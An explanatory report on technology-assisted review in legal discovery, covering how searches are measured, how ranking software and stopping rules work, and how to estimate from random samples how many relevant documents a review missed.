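# Technology-assisted review in legal discovery and estimating how many relevant documents it missed

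## What discovery requires and how a search is measured

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is a way of searching the files of a party to a lawsuit when there are too many for people to read. Software ranks or labels the documents, guided by human judgments or written instructions, and lawyers read only some of them. In early rulings, judges called it "predictive coding" or "computer-assisted review". By 2020, courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia had approved its use, as Grossman and Cormack recount in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020). TAR saves a lot of labour, but it leaves uncertainty about how many relevant documents are among those nobody read.

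### Who asks and who searches

Discovery is the stage of a civil lawsuit, before trial, in which each side can obtain relevant documents from the other. Suppose an engineer sues her former employer over her dismissal. Her lawyers send the company a written request, perhaps for all messages about the decision to dismiss her. She is the requesting party, and the company is the producing party, which must search its own files and hand over everything the request covers except privileged material, such as letters to its lawyers. Discovery is used mainly in common-law countries. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) notes that litigants in Germany can demand only documents they can identify individually, whereas American litigants can ask for a whole category.

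So the side that runs the search may have the least to gain from a thorough one. The engineer does not know what is on the company's servers, and *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010) describes the requesting side as flying "blind". She can challenge the search if the documents she received point to a gap, such as a reply without the message it answers, or a key witness whose mailbox nobody checked. If no other document mentions a missing one, she has no grounds for a challenge. The company could look for it in its files, but it has not read the missing document either.

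This mattered less with paper, because lawyers could open the boxes and go through them page by page. Email made that impractical. In the US government's racketeering case against the tobacco companies, filed in 1999, hand-built keyword queries selected about 200,000 of 18 million White House emails. According to Oard and colleagues, 25 people then spent six months reading the selected emails. The manual review excluded the other 17.8 million or so.

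### What Rule 26 demands

In US federal courts the governing text is Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". The judge Paul W. Grimm, in *Are We Insane?*, explains proportionality in plain words: the costs to the parties should not be unduly great given what is at stake. The rule names six considerations:

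- the importance of the issues
- the amount of money in dispute
- each side's access to the information
- each side's resources
- how much the discovery would help to resolve the issues
- whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit

Most of these considerations date from 1983. An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2015 moved them back into the definition of what a party may obtain. The Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies had issued guidelines on the amendment that September. In its note in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the committee cautions that money is only one factor, since a case about employment practices or free speech may matter far beyond the sum claimed. It adds that where one side holds nearly all the information, the heavier burden of responding falls on that side, "and properly so".

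Rule 26(g) requires counsel to sign each discovery request, response and objection, certifying that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. Oard and colleagues note that although lawyers certify a "complete" good-faith response, the rules have never required a perfect search, and they cite a 2010 New York federal ruling for the point that courts do not expect perfection. A court can still punish a party for handing over too little, or for burying the relevant documents under irrelevant ones.

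The rule gives no figure for how much a reasonable search must find. In practice, according to *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022), searches typically miss some relevant documents, and the parties go to court over whether the producing party should look further. To argue about that sensibly, they need a way to express how much a search missed.

### The measures

In this report, a document is relevant if it falls within what the other side asked for. Courts and practitioners often call such documents "responsive". One passage bearing on a contested issue is enough to make the whole document relevant.

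Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents. Oard and Webber cite a practitioner's figure of 50 to 60 documents an hour as the industry average, so one person would need about 20,000 hours to read everything. The company instead uses software to rank the documents. Its lawyers read 100,000 and find 8,000 relevant ones. The other 900,000 form the unreviewed set, which practitioners also call the "null set" or "discard pile". We assume for now that the lawyers judge every document correctly. M is the number of relevant documents in the unreviewed set.

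| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by lawyers | 8,000 | 92,000 | 100,000 |
| Unreviewed set | M (unknown) | 900,000 − M (unknown) | 900,000 |
| Whole collection | 8,000 + M | 992,000 − M | 1,000,000 |

The standard measures are ratios of cells in this table.

- Precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant: 8,000 / 100,000, or 8%. "Selected" here means selected for reading. The company hands over only the 8,000.
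- Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the process found: 8,000 / (8,000 + M).
- Prevalence, or "richness", is the share of the whole collection that is relevant: (8,000 + M) / 1,000,000.
- Elusion is the share of the unreviewed set that is relevant: M / 900,000.

Precision uses only the top row, which the lawyers have fully counted. The other three measures depend on M, the number of relevant documents missed. Recall is 80% if M is 2,000, 50% if M is 8,000, and 20% if M is 32,000. In each case the lawyers would have read the same 100,000 documents and found the same 8,000 relevant ones, with the same precision of 8%. They cannot tell from their work so far which case is true, because their counts are consistent with any recall between 0.9% and 100%.

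Precision and recall also trade off against each other. The company could guarantee 100% recall by reading all million documents, but precision would fall to the prevalence. It could probably get very high precision by reading only the few documents at the top of the ranking, while missing nearly all the relevant documents, so high precision alone should not reassure the engineer.

Elusion, the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, is the measure most likely to mislead a newcomer, because it sounds like the share of relevant documents that the search missed. When M is 2,000, elusion is about 0.2%, but the search has missed 20% of the relevant documents. Elusion is still only 3.6% when M is 32,000 and the search has missed 80%. Oard and Webber give the extreme case, in which elusion is low but the search finds nothing relevant. For example, if the collection contains 9,000 relevant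 documents and the lawyers read 100,000 documents without finding any of them, elusion is 1% and recall is zero. Elusion is attractive in practice because people can estimate it by reading a random sample of the unreviewed set, known as an elusion sample.

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that recall refers to the entire collection and the overall effort, whether the parties used keywords, TAR, human readers or some mixture. It criticises vendors and commentators who would validate only the TAR tool. If the company had first removed half its files with a keyword filter and ranked only the rest, the relevant documents in the removed half would still count as missed.

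Recall counts every relevant document equally. A search with 90% recall can therefore be less useful than one with 60% recall, if it missed the memo that decides the case and the other missed only routine copies and meeting invitations. Oard and Webber call graded relevance under-examined in this field, and most of the figures that lawyers quote are based on classifying each document as simply relevant or not.

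### What searchers notice: the Blair and Maron study

The classic evidence that experienced lawyers do not sense when M is large comes from Blair and Maron (1985), *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. They tested STAIRS, an IBM program that retrieved documents by the words in them, on just under 40,000 documents (roughly 350,000 pages) held for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, later identified the case as San Francisco's $237 million suit against the contractors who built the Bay Area's rapid transit system. He describes a contract dispute over cost overruns, delays and poor performance. Grossman and Cormack describe it as a case about a train accident, but an accident was only one of the issues.

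The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew the case turned each request into a query and sent copies of the results to the lawyer, who graded every document as "vital", "satisfactory", "marginally relevant" or "irrelevant" and could ask for any number of further searches. The lawyers had stipulated that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning that the lawyer judged them to include at least that share. The famous 75% is therefore a threshold the lawyers believed they had met, not a calculated figure.

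The researchers then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be unmanageably large. Instead, they sampled the groups of documents most likely to include missed ones. If a successful query had required four terms, they looked at documents that contained only three of the four, then two, then one, which gives 14 groups, one for each combination of terms. They drew random samples from such groups and gave them to the lawyers to grade, without telling them that these were test samples.

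Blair and Maron calculated results for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their method. Precision averaged 79%. Recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Only one of the 40 searches reached the 75% recall that the lawyers thought they had reached every time.

The 20% figure is an upper limit, sampling error aside, because relevant documents outside the sampled groups did not enter the calculation. Blair and Maron thought they might not have found even half of the relevant documents the searches had missed. If they found exactly half, the true average would be nearer 11%. Blair mentions that the researchers also drew a random sample from the whole collection and found no missed relevant documents in it. An evaluator who relied on that sample alone might have concluded that the searches were complete. But a typical request had only 100 to 200 relevant documents among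 the 40,000, so a modest random sample could easily contain none of the missing ones.

The searches failed because people do not use the words a searcher expects. The lawyers looked for "accident", while employees involved in it wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. For one request the paralegals used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that brought up relevant documents. Adding terms to shorten an overlong list of results made the searches miss even more. If a query requires five terms, and there is a 70% chance that the searcher thinks of each one and a 70% chance that it occurs in a given relevant document, the query finds 0.7^10, or under 3%, of the relevant documents, assuming all these chances are independent. That assumption overstates the loss, since words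 about one subject tend to occur together, but requiring more terms does reduce the share of relevant documents found.

It is harder to tell why the lawyers did not notice. They saw only what the searches returned, and about four in five of those documents were relevant. Finding plenty makes it seem that little remains hidden, an illusion Blair calls the "fallacy of abundance", a term he takes from the information scientist Don Swanson. Grossman and Cormack likewise conclude from the study that people mistake high precision for high recall. That is plausible, but Blair and Maron found only weak evidence for it when they tested it. Searches that satisfied the lawyer at the first attempt had an average precision of 85.4%, against 79% overall, and the difference was not statistically significant.

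The 20% figure can't be assumed to hold for modern software, because it comes from one collection and one keyword system, with two lawyers judging relevance. The study's best-known critic, the computer scientist Gerard Salton, argued in 1986 that such recall was typical of working systems and even rather good. That defends STAIRS, but it would also mean that other searches missed most of the relevant documents. Searchers have been overconfident elsewhere too. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2009 experiment by Dostert and Kelly in which most participants reported having found 51–60% of the relevant documents, when average recall was 7%.

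Wherever a filter decides what people will look at, the same difficulty arises in knowing what they can justifiably say about the items it passed over and nobody examined. This applies to documents in legal discovery, and also to the plans an AI system proposes when a program reads them and marks only some for human examination.

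## How the software ranks documents and when the reading stops

In the example, software ranked the company's million documents and the lawyers stopped reading after 100,000. Choosing where to stop is harder than ranking, because the lawyers don't know M, the number of relevant documents they haven't read.

### How software scores a document

Most TAR tools learn from documents that lawyers have labelled. The software first turns every document into a list of numbers, one for each word it tracks. In a common scheme, TF-IDF, a word gets a high number if it occurs often in the document and rarely in the rest of the collection.

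A learning algorithm then works out which words point towards relevance. One that does this well, according to Grossman and Cormack (2016), in *Continuous Active Learning for TAR*, is logistic regression. It gives each word a weight w and estimates the probability p that a document is relevant:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's are the document's numbers and b is a constant. Training adjusts b and the weights until p is high for the documents that lawyers labelled relevant and low for the others. Grossman and Cormack give the example of searching 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida for messages about Apple Inc. After a few labels, "Steve Jobs" might count in favour of a document and "Mrs. Apple" against it.

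The ranking therefore depends on the words in the labelled documents. Employees in Blair and Maron's case referred to an accident as an "unfortunate situation". If none of the labelled documents contains that phrase, the software gives it no weight. A document with no other sign of relevance will then rank low in the list.

### Training once, with a seed set and a control set

In the older design, training comes first and most of the reading comes afterwards. Grossman and Cormack set out the usual steps:

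1. The lawyers draw documents at random, set them aside and label them. They go on until this control set contains enough relevant documents, for example 70.
2. They label a separate seed set, which they may choose at random or by any other means, and the software trains on it.
3. The software proposes more documents for labelling, typically the ones it is least certain about, and retrains on the new labels.
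4. After each round the software scores the control set. Training ends when its predictions there stop improving, which vendors call "stabilisation".
5. The software scores the whole collection, and the lawyers read everything above a cutoff.

This is simple active learning (SAL). In simple passive learning (SPL), people choose all the training documents. They often use no control set and instead count "overturns", the documents on which a reviewer disagrees with the software.

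The control set helps the lawyers choose the cutoff. If 56 of its 70 relevant documents score above 0.3, reading every document in the collection that scores above 0.3 should find about 80% of the relevant ones, give or take nine percentage points. This estimate is fair because the lawyers drew the control set at random and the software never trained on it.

It also takes a lot of work. If 1% of the collection is relevant, the lawyers must label about 7,000 random documents to find 70 relevant ones, which takes one person about 130 hours at the usual reading speed. If they change their minds about what counts as relevant halfway through, they have to relabel the set.

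### Continuous active learning

In continuous active learning (CAL), the software learns from the lawyers' labels throughout the review instead of in a separate training stage. The lawyers start with one relevant document, either a real one or one they make up. The software ranks the collection, and the lawyers read and label the documents at the top. The software then retrains on all the labels so far and re-ranks the rest. They repeat this until hardly any of the top documents are relevant.

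A few borderline judgments can change which documents the software presents next. In the Apple search, the software treats "TechNet" as a sign of relevance because the word occurs in a relevant message. Later it presents a message about TechNet and broadband that has nothing to do with Apple. Counsel marks the message as not relevant, and the software gives the word less weight. After counsel has reviewed 70 relevant and 38 irrelevant documents, the software presents one about money for technology in schools, which doesn't mention Apple. If counsel takes a broad view of relevance and marks it relevant, more documents about school technology will follow.

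Cormack and Grossman later removed the remaining settings in a version called AutoTAR. It begins with a batch of one document and makes each batch about a tenth larger than the last, so it retrains most often at the start, when it has the fewest labels. It also temporarily treats some randomly chosen unread documents as irrelevant, which is reasonable when nearly all unread documents are.

Even with CAL, reading everything near the top becomes expensive if tens of thousands of documents are relevant. Cormack and Grossman's scalable CAL (S-CAL), from 2016, keeps the loop, but the lawyers read only a random sample of each large batch. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 documents, and the lawyers read 50 and find 10 relevant. Each document they read represents 20, so the software estimates that the batch contains 200 relevant documents. It trains on the 50 labels, sets the whole batch aside and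 continues down the ranking to the bottom.

The running total of these weighted counts is an estimated gain curve, which plots relevant documents found against documents read. Its final height estimates how many relevant documents exist, and the lawyers can use the curve to estimate how far down the ranking they would have to read to find 80% of them. AutoStop, a method that Li and Kanoulas published in 2020, is similar. It picks documents at random, giving higher-ranked ones a better chance, and weights each relevant document it picks by the inverse of its chance of selection.

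The estimate is least reliable at the bottom of the ranking. If 1% of a batch of 10,000 is relevant, a random sample of 50 will contain no relevant documents about 60% of the time, and the software will estimate that the batch has none when it has 100. If the sample contains one, the estimate will be 200. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, call such methods "interventional" because they work only if the software selects documents in a prescribed way. That is often impractical, because most lawyers use commercial tools they can't modify, and they often also have to read documents found through keyword searches or tips.

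### The 2014 comparison of training methods

In 2014, Cormack and Grossman compared SPL, SAL and CAL using open-source software they wrote to simulate each method. They ran it on data from the 2009 round of TREC, a US government-sponsored series of retrieval tests, and from four legal matters in which they had worked. *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2018) reports that CAL found the largest share of the relevant documents for a given amount of reading. SAL could match it only with the right settings and at one particular level of effort. SPL did much worse than either.

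Grossman and Cormack developed CAL and advocate it, and they also helped to run the TREC tests in 2015 and 2016 that used AutoTAR as the baseline. The collections included governors' emails, news clippings and hospital records. No participant consistently found more relevant documents than AutoTAR for the same effort, even teams that added their own keyword searches and hand-picked examples. More independent support comes from Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024). If each method had stopped exactly on reaching 95% recall, people would have had to read 22% of a collection on average with AutoTAR, 33% with the rival method and 51% with AutoStop.

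These comparisons measure effort in documents, but clients pay for hours. Lewis and colleagues point out that CAL is the better choice when every reader costs the same. If senior lawyers train the software and a cheaper team does most of the reading, it can cost less to finish training first and then hand the remaining documents to the cheaper team.

### Review by a language model from written instructions

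A large language model needs no labelled examples from the case, because its training on a vast amount of text allows it to follow instructions in ordinary language. The lawyers write down what the dispute is about, who the main people are, what the request covers and what it leaves out, as they would for a new colleague. The software gives the model these instructions with one document, and the model returns a label, perhaps with a score or a short reason. The lawyers check the labels on some documents, rewrite the instructions where the model went wrong, and then run the model on the whole collection.

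Such a model may well connect "unfortunate situation" with an accident, which a system of word weights can't do without an example. But if the instructions leave out a category, the model may reject every document in it, and nobody will notice without reading some of the rejected documents. The lawyers also need to measure the result on fresh documents. On the ones they used to improve the instructions, the result will look better than it is, just as it would if they trained on the control set.

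A language model can also take the lawyer's place in a CAL loop. In *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026) have a language model judge each document, and they describe CAL as one of several policies for deciding whether to keep reading an existing ranking or generate a new one. They count every judgment as one unit of work, regardless of the document's length.

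If the model labels the whole collection, no one has to decide when to stop, but the lawyers still don't read the documents it rejected, so they still don't know M. If the model works through a ranking, someone has to decide when to end the search. Huo and colleagues avoid that decision by giving each policy a budget equal to the number of known relevant documents. They acknowledge that this would not work as a stopping rule, since a real searcher doesn't know that number.

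### Why the latest batch is a poor guide to the rest

Lawyers can't tell how many relevant documents remain from the last batch they read, because the software picked that batch for its high scores, not at random from the unread documents. Suppose that 10 of the last 1,000 documents were relevant and 900,000 are still unread. The share of unread documents that are relevant could be 1%, the same as in the last batch, which would make M 9,000 and recall only 47%. It could also be 0.1%, which would make M 900 and recall about 90%.

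The 1% is a ceiling on the share of relevant documents among those ranked lower only if the ranking is good all the way down. Suppose half of the relevant emails discuss the engineer's dismissal openly and the other half refer to it by a code name that appears in none of the labelled documents. The software brings up some of the open emails first, learns from them and then brings up the rest of that half. The yield then drops to almost nothing, although half of the relevant documents are still unread.

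Grossman and Cormack tested for such blind spots. They found that when CAL had found nearly all the relevant documents overall, it had also found nearly all of each file type and subtopic, and they report that other researchers have reproduced this. They suggest that when one kind of document becomes scarce, the software turns to another. But the finding applies to searches that have already reached high recall, and lawyers deciding whether to stop don't yet know whether theirs has.

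### Stopping when the yield falls

Many reviews stop when they are finding few new relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack compare this to making popcorn, where it is reasonable to assume that most of the kernels have popped once the popping has nearly stopped. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, give an economic argument. If one document in 50 is relevant, reviewers must read about 50 documents to find the next relevant one, and at some point that effort is out of proportion to the document's value. This argument fits Rule 26 rather well. Lawyers can use it to decide whether to continue, but not to estimate how many relevant documents they have missed.

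The formal versions differ mainly in how they define "falling". In one that Grossman and Cormack found simple and effective, the lawyers stop once they have read 1,000 more irrelevant documents than relevant ones. This rule did as well as more complicated ones at TREC in 2016, though Grossman and Cormack call for more research. On a hard request, it can stop the reading far too early. If only 30% of the top-ranked documents are relevant from the start, the lawyers will stop after reading about 2,500 documents, 750 of them relevant. If the collection contains 10,000 relevant documents, recall is 7.5%.

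The "knee" method, also by Cormack and Grossman, looks for the bend in the gain curve. It divides the share of documents that were relevant before the bend by the share since, and the review stops when this ratio is high enough. Once the lawyers have found at least 150 relevant documents, a ratio of six is enough. The required ratio is higher when they have found fewer, reaching 106 at 50 relevant documents. Suppose 60% of the first 10,000 documents were relevant and only 10% of the next 2,000. The ratio is six, so the review stops, even though the lawyers are still finding relevant documents.

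Their "budget" method adds a safeguard for requests with few relevant documents. The review stops when the ratio is at least six and the lawyers have read at least 10 × C / R documents, where C is the size of the collection and R is the number of relevant documents found so far. If they have found 50 relevant documents in a collection of a million, they must read at least 200,000. If they have found 8,000, the minimum is 1,250, so the safeguard has practically no effect in a case like the company's. The review also stops if the lawyers have read three quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman designed both rules for a recall of 70%, and Yang and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt them to another target.

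Yang and colleagues propose their own rule, Quant, which does estimate recall. The software adds up the probabilities p it has already computed for all the unread documents, and the total is its estimate of M. The probabilities have to be accurate, because small errors add up over a large unread set. If the average p among 900,000 documents is 0.01 when it should be 0.002, the software will estimate 9,000 missed documents instead of 1,800.

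Yang and colleagues report that Quant hit a range of recall targets accurately. When Bron and colleagues tested it on other data, it greatly overestimated how many relevant documents were missing. Reviews with a recall target of 70% continued until they reached an average recall of 98%, and people read 45% of the collection.

### Stopping on a random sample

A random sample removes the dependence on the ranking. The lawyers draw it from the whole collection before the review starts, and people label it. During the review, the software tracks how many of the sample's relevant documents the reviewers have reached. The obvious rule is to stop as soon as they have reached, say, 80% of them, and Lewis and colleagues say that practitioners widely use it.

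On average, this stops too early. Lewis and colleagues demonstrate it with a simple collection in which every document is relevant and the goal is 50% recall. With a sample of ten, the review stops when it reaches the fifth sample document. The ten documents divide the collection into 11 stretches of equal average length, so the fifth lies on average 5/11 of the way through, and expected recall is about 45%. With a sample of 100, expected recall is 49.5%, so the average shortfall shrinks quickly as the sample grows. The larger problem is that any single review has roughly an even chance of falling short of its goal.

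Repeated testing makes this worse. Lawyers commonly run CAL until the yield drops, draw a random sample of the unread documents, and stop if it contains few or no relevant ones. Otherwise they add the sample to the training data, continue the review and test again. Each test gives an inadequate search another chance to pass by luck. If such a search has a 20% chance of passing each test and doesn't improve in between, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five.

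Lewis and colleagues solve the problem by fixing the stopping point in advance. Their quantile binomial confidence bound (QBCB) rule works like this for 80% recall at 95% confidence. Imagine that the review runs to the end, and mark the point at which the lawyers have read 80% of all relevant documents. Nobody knows where that point is, but each relevant document in the random sample has an 80% chance of coming before it. Suppose the sample contains r relevant documents and the lawyers stop on reaching the j-th of them. They have stopped too early only if at least j of the r come before the mark. So j has to be large enough that

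Σ (from k = j to r) C(r, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(r−k) ≤ 0.05,

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of r.

With 13 relevant documents in the sample, the chance that all of them come before the mark is 0.8^13, or 5.5%, which is too high. With 14, it is 4.4%, so the smallest workable sample has 14 relevant documents, and the lawyers must reach every one before they stop. With 22, they may leave one unread. The table gives some of the combinations Lewis and colleagues calculated. The third column is simple arithmetic for a collection in which 1% of documents are relevant.

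| Relevant documents in the sample (r) | Number to reach before stopping (j) | Random documents to label at 1% prevalence | Upper 95% bound on recall at the stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 1,400 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 2,200 | 99.8% |
| 30 | 28 | 3,000 | 98.8% |
| 50 | 45 | 5,000 | 96.0% |
| 158 | 135 | 15,800 | 89.8% |
| 457 | 380 | 45,700 | 86.0% |

Every row gives the same 95% assurance of at least 80% recall. A larger sample lets the lawyers stop sooner, with less risk of overshooting 80%. Overshooting adds work because the last relevant documents tend to lie far apart in the ranking, so each extra point of recall takes more reading than the one before. Lewis and colleagues add that a party that would rather hand over nothing, but must hand over 80% of the relevant documents, does not benefit when its lawyers hand over 90%.

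A test of the trade-off used about 161,000 Reuters news stories, nine topics and 100 random samples of each size. For one topic, with a prevalence of 3%, the worst run using a sample with 14 relevant documents required reading 152,324 documents, almost the whole collection. Samples with 129 relevant documents required the least reading in the worst case. For stories about Algeria, the smallest sample required the least reading. Only 0.24% of the stories were relevant, so finding each relevant document for the sample meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones, and the ranking was so good that the review found every relevant story within 6,400 documents.

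A major strength of the QBCB rule is that its guarantee holds even if the software ranks documents poorly, though a poor ranking makes the review longer. If half the relevant emails use a code name, about half of those in the sample will too, and the review can't stop until it has reached most of them.

The guarantee depends on the labels in the sample. Because the rule requires 14 out of 14, a single irrelevant document mistakenly labelled relevant could keep the review going almost to the end. To avoid bias, the people who label the sample should also be different from the main reviewers. The rule counts a relevant document as found once a reviewer has read it, even if the reviewer wrongly marks it as irrelevant, so 80% recall here means that reviewers have read 80% of the relevant documents. The rule also assumes a fixed collection, which is awkward when new files keep arriving.

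Lewis and colleagues found only one valid rule of this kind that predates QBCB, Cormack and Grossman's "target" method. The lawyers sample documents at random until they have ten relevant ones, then run CAL until it has found all ten. Cormack and Grossman claimed 70% recall with 95% confidence, but by the calculation above, ten documents support about 74%.

In 2020, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen proposed a different way to use random sampling. Reviewers follow the ranking until a statistical test suggests that they have found enough relevant documents, then read random documents until a stricter test confirms it.

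### Estimating the unseen number from overlaps

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and fishing again. If most of the second catch is already marked, few fish escaped both catches. Bron and colleagues apply this idea to documents. They replace the single ranking program with five members, four that use different learning algorithms and one that picks documents at random. At each step the software chooses a member to propose a document. A person labels the document, and the software reuses that label if another member proposes the same document later.

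The software then counts f₁, the relevant documents that exactly one member has proposed, and f₂, those that exactly two have proposed. An estimator that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1987 gives the number that none has proposed:

f₀ ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

The formula comes from the Poisson distribution. If N documents are relevant and each turns up λ times on average, we expect that Ne^(−λ) documents will never turn up, Nλe^(−λ) will turn up once and Nλ²e^(−λ)/2 will turn up twice. Substituting the last two values into the formula gives Ne^(−λ), the expected number still missing.

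In one run on a collection of 2,481 scientific papers, people had found 92 relevant papers after 500 readings. Of these, 40 had been proposed by only one member each, 33 by two, and 19 by three or more. The formula gives 40² / (2 × 33), or about 24 missing, for a total of 116. The true total was 120, but the 95% interval ran from 103 to 145, so recall could have been anywhere from 63% to 89%.

If some documents are harder to find than others, the formula gives a lower bound on the number missing. Bron and colleagues argue that it is often a good estimate anyway, and that their members search independently, so a find by one doesn't make a find by another more likely. But all four learning programs use the same word counts, so an email that uses a code name is hard for all of them to find, and only the random member has a fair chance of finding it. A group of such emails would barely affect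 f₁ or f₂, so the estimate of missed documents would be too low and recall would look higher than it was.

Bron and colleagues tested the method and many alternatives on 94 collections of papers for systematic reviews, in which scientists try to find every study on a question. They ran each rule 30 times per collection, from different starting documents. The table gives averages over all runs. Chao's estimator and AutoStop had a target of 95% recall and used the cautious end of the confidence interval.

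| Rule | Share of the collection read | Average recall | Runs that reached 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 35% | 97% | 76% |
| Target (ten random relevant documents) | 38% | 92% | 48% |
| Chao's estimator | 40% | 96% | 70% |
| 200 irrelevant documents in a row | 41% | 98% | 89% |
| AutoStop | 74% | 98% | 89% |
| Knee | 82% | 99% | 93% |
| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen | 82% | 100% | 100% |

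The target method is designed to reach only 70% recall, and it did so in 97% of runs. The knee method looks thorough mostly because it failed to stop in two thirds of the runs, so people read the entire collection. Chao's estimator fell short of its target in 90% of runs with the plain estimate, and still did in 30% with the cautious end of a 95% interval. For a target of 95%, the budget method required less reading and succeeded more often, but it gives the lawyers no estimate of recall to show anyone.

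These percentages are not a reliable guide for a lawsuit. A typical collection in the test had 3,000 to 5,000 papers, so 200 irrelevant ones in a row made up a substantial part of it. Among a million documents, a run of 200 irrelevant ones could easily be a gap between two groups of relevant emails.

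## Sampling the unreviewed documents

Suppose the company's lawyers stopped reading after finding 8,000 relevant documents, leaving 900,000 unopened. The most direct way to estimate M, the number of relevant documents among those 900,000, is to read a random sample of them. This works whether the software ranked the documents well or badly.

Producing parties commonly sample the documents they marked as not responsive. EDRM's *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (2026), a case note from an e-discovery industry group, describes a lawsuit in which the parties disagreed about how much of the review to check but accepted that a producing party should read a "statistically valid random sample" of those documents.

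### From a sample to a number of missed documents

Elusion sampling takes six steps:

1. The lawyers fix the cutoff, so that they know exactly which documents are in the unreviewed set.
2. The software draws documents from that set at random, giving each one the same chance.
3. People read and label every document in the sample.
4. They divide the number of relevant documents in the sample by the sample size, which gives an estimate of elusion.
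5. They compute an upper confidence bound on elusion.
6. They multiply both figures by the size of the unreviewed set.

If the company samples 3,000 documents and finds six relevant ones, the estimated elusion is 6 / 3,000, or 0.2%. Applying that rate to all 900,000 gives an estimated 1,800 missed documents.

Another sample of 3,000 could easily have contained three relevant documents, or ten, so 1,800 is only a best guess. The usual way to express the uncertainty is an exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It covers every elusion rate that is reasonably compatible with finding six. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding six or fewer is

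Σ (from k = 0 to 6) C(3000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(3000−k),

where C again counts the possible choices of documents. This chance shrinks as p grows. It reaches 2.5% when p is 0.435%, which is the upper end of the interval. At the lower end, 0.073%, the chance of finding six or more is 2.5%. Multiplying both ends by 900,000 gives a 95% interval of roughly 660 to 3,900 missed documents.

The engineer suing the company cares mostly about the upper end of the range. A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% risk of error there, which gives about 3,550 missed documents. Lawyers should state whether they are using a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval, because both are labeled "95%".

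A common shortcut is to take the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it gives 360 to 3,240, which is too low at both ends. If the sample contains no relevant documents, the shortcut gives an interval from zero to zero, even though such a sample doesn't prove that the company missed nothing.

Elusion sampling also works for keyword searches. In the patent case *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, the sample came from documents that the parties' search terms had not matched, according to the law firm Sidley. The plaintiff found two more relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 from the 590,706 unreviewed documents, according to the ruling, which FindLaw reproduces. By the same arithmetic, the search missed about 490 relevant documents, with a 95% interval of 60 to 1,780.

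### When the sample contains nothing relevant

A clean sample is good news, but it still leaves room for missed documents. If the true elusion rate is p, each sampled document has a chance of 1 − p of being irrelevant, and all n of them are irrelevant with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to δ, the accepted risk of error:

p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

With δ at 5% and 3,000 clean documents, p is 0.0998%, so the company could still have missed about 900 documents. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the 95% bound is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

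*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) rearranges the formula to find how many documents people must read to reach a given bound. The table shows the paper's sample sizes for 95% confidence, plus a last row calculated with the same formula. The third column applies each bound to the company's 900,000 documents.

| Upper bound on elusion | Documents to read, all irrelevant | Missed documents still possible |
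|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 90,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 45,000 |
| 2% | 149 | 18,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,000 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 4,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 900 |

Reading 299 documents takes one person about six hours at the usual speed. Even if all of them are irrelevant, the company could have missed more relevant documents than it found.

### Choosing the sample size

Many lawyers choose a sample size from a standard setting in their software instead of from the number of missed relevant documents they could tolerate. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, by the e-discovery practitioner Lilith Bat-Leah, gives an example with 100,000 unreviewed documents. Set to 95% confidence and a 5% margin of error, the software draws a sample of 383. Reviewers find five relevant documents in it, so the search missed somewhere between 400 and 3,000.

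The 5% margin setting is misleading here because it means five percentage points. That is 5,000 documents in a set of 100,000, and 45,000 of the company's 900,000. Such a margin is useful for an opinion poll in which about half the people say yes, but it is of little use when the true rate is a fraction of a percent.

Bat-Leah recommends calculating the sample size from the number of misses the lawyers can tolerate. In her example, they have found 4,000 relevant documents and can tolerate at most 1,333 misses, or 1.33% of the unreviewed set. They expect the actual rate, called elusion, to be about half that. Her formula gives a sample size of 1,078 documents, and the search passes if no more than seven of them are relevant.

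Some tests allow a few relevant documents in the sample, but some lawyers use a stricter test called "accept on zero", in which the search passes only if the sample contains none. This test needs the smallest sample for a given bound, but Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, shows that it also rejects most of the searches it should accept.

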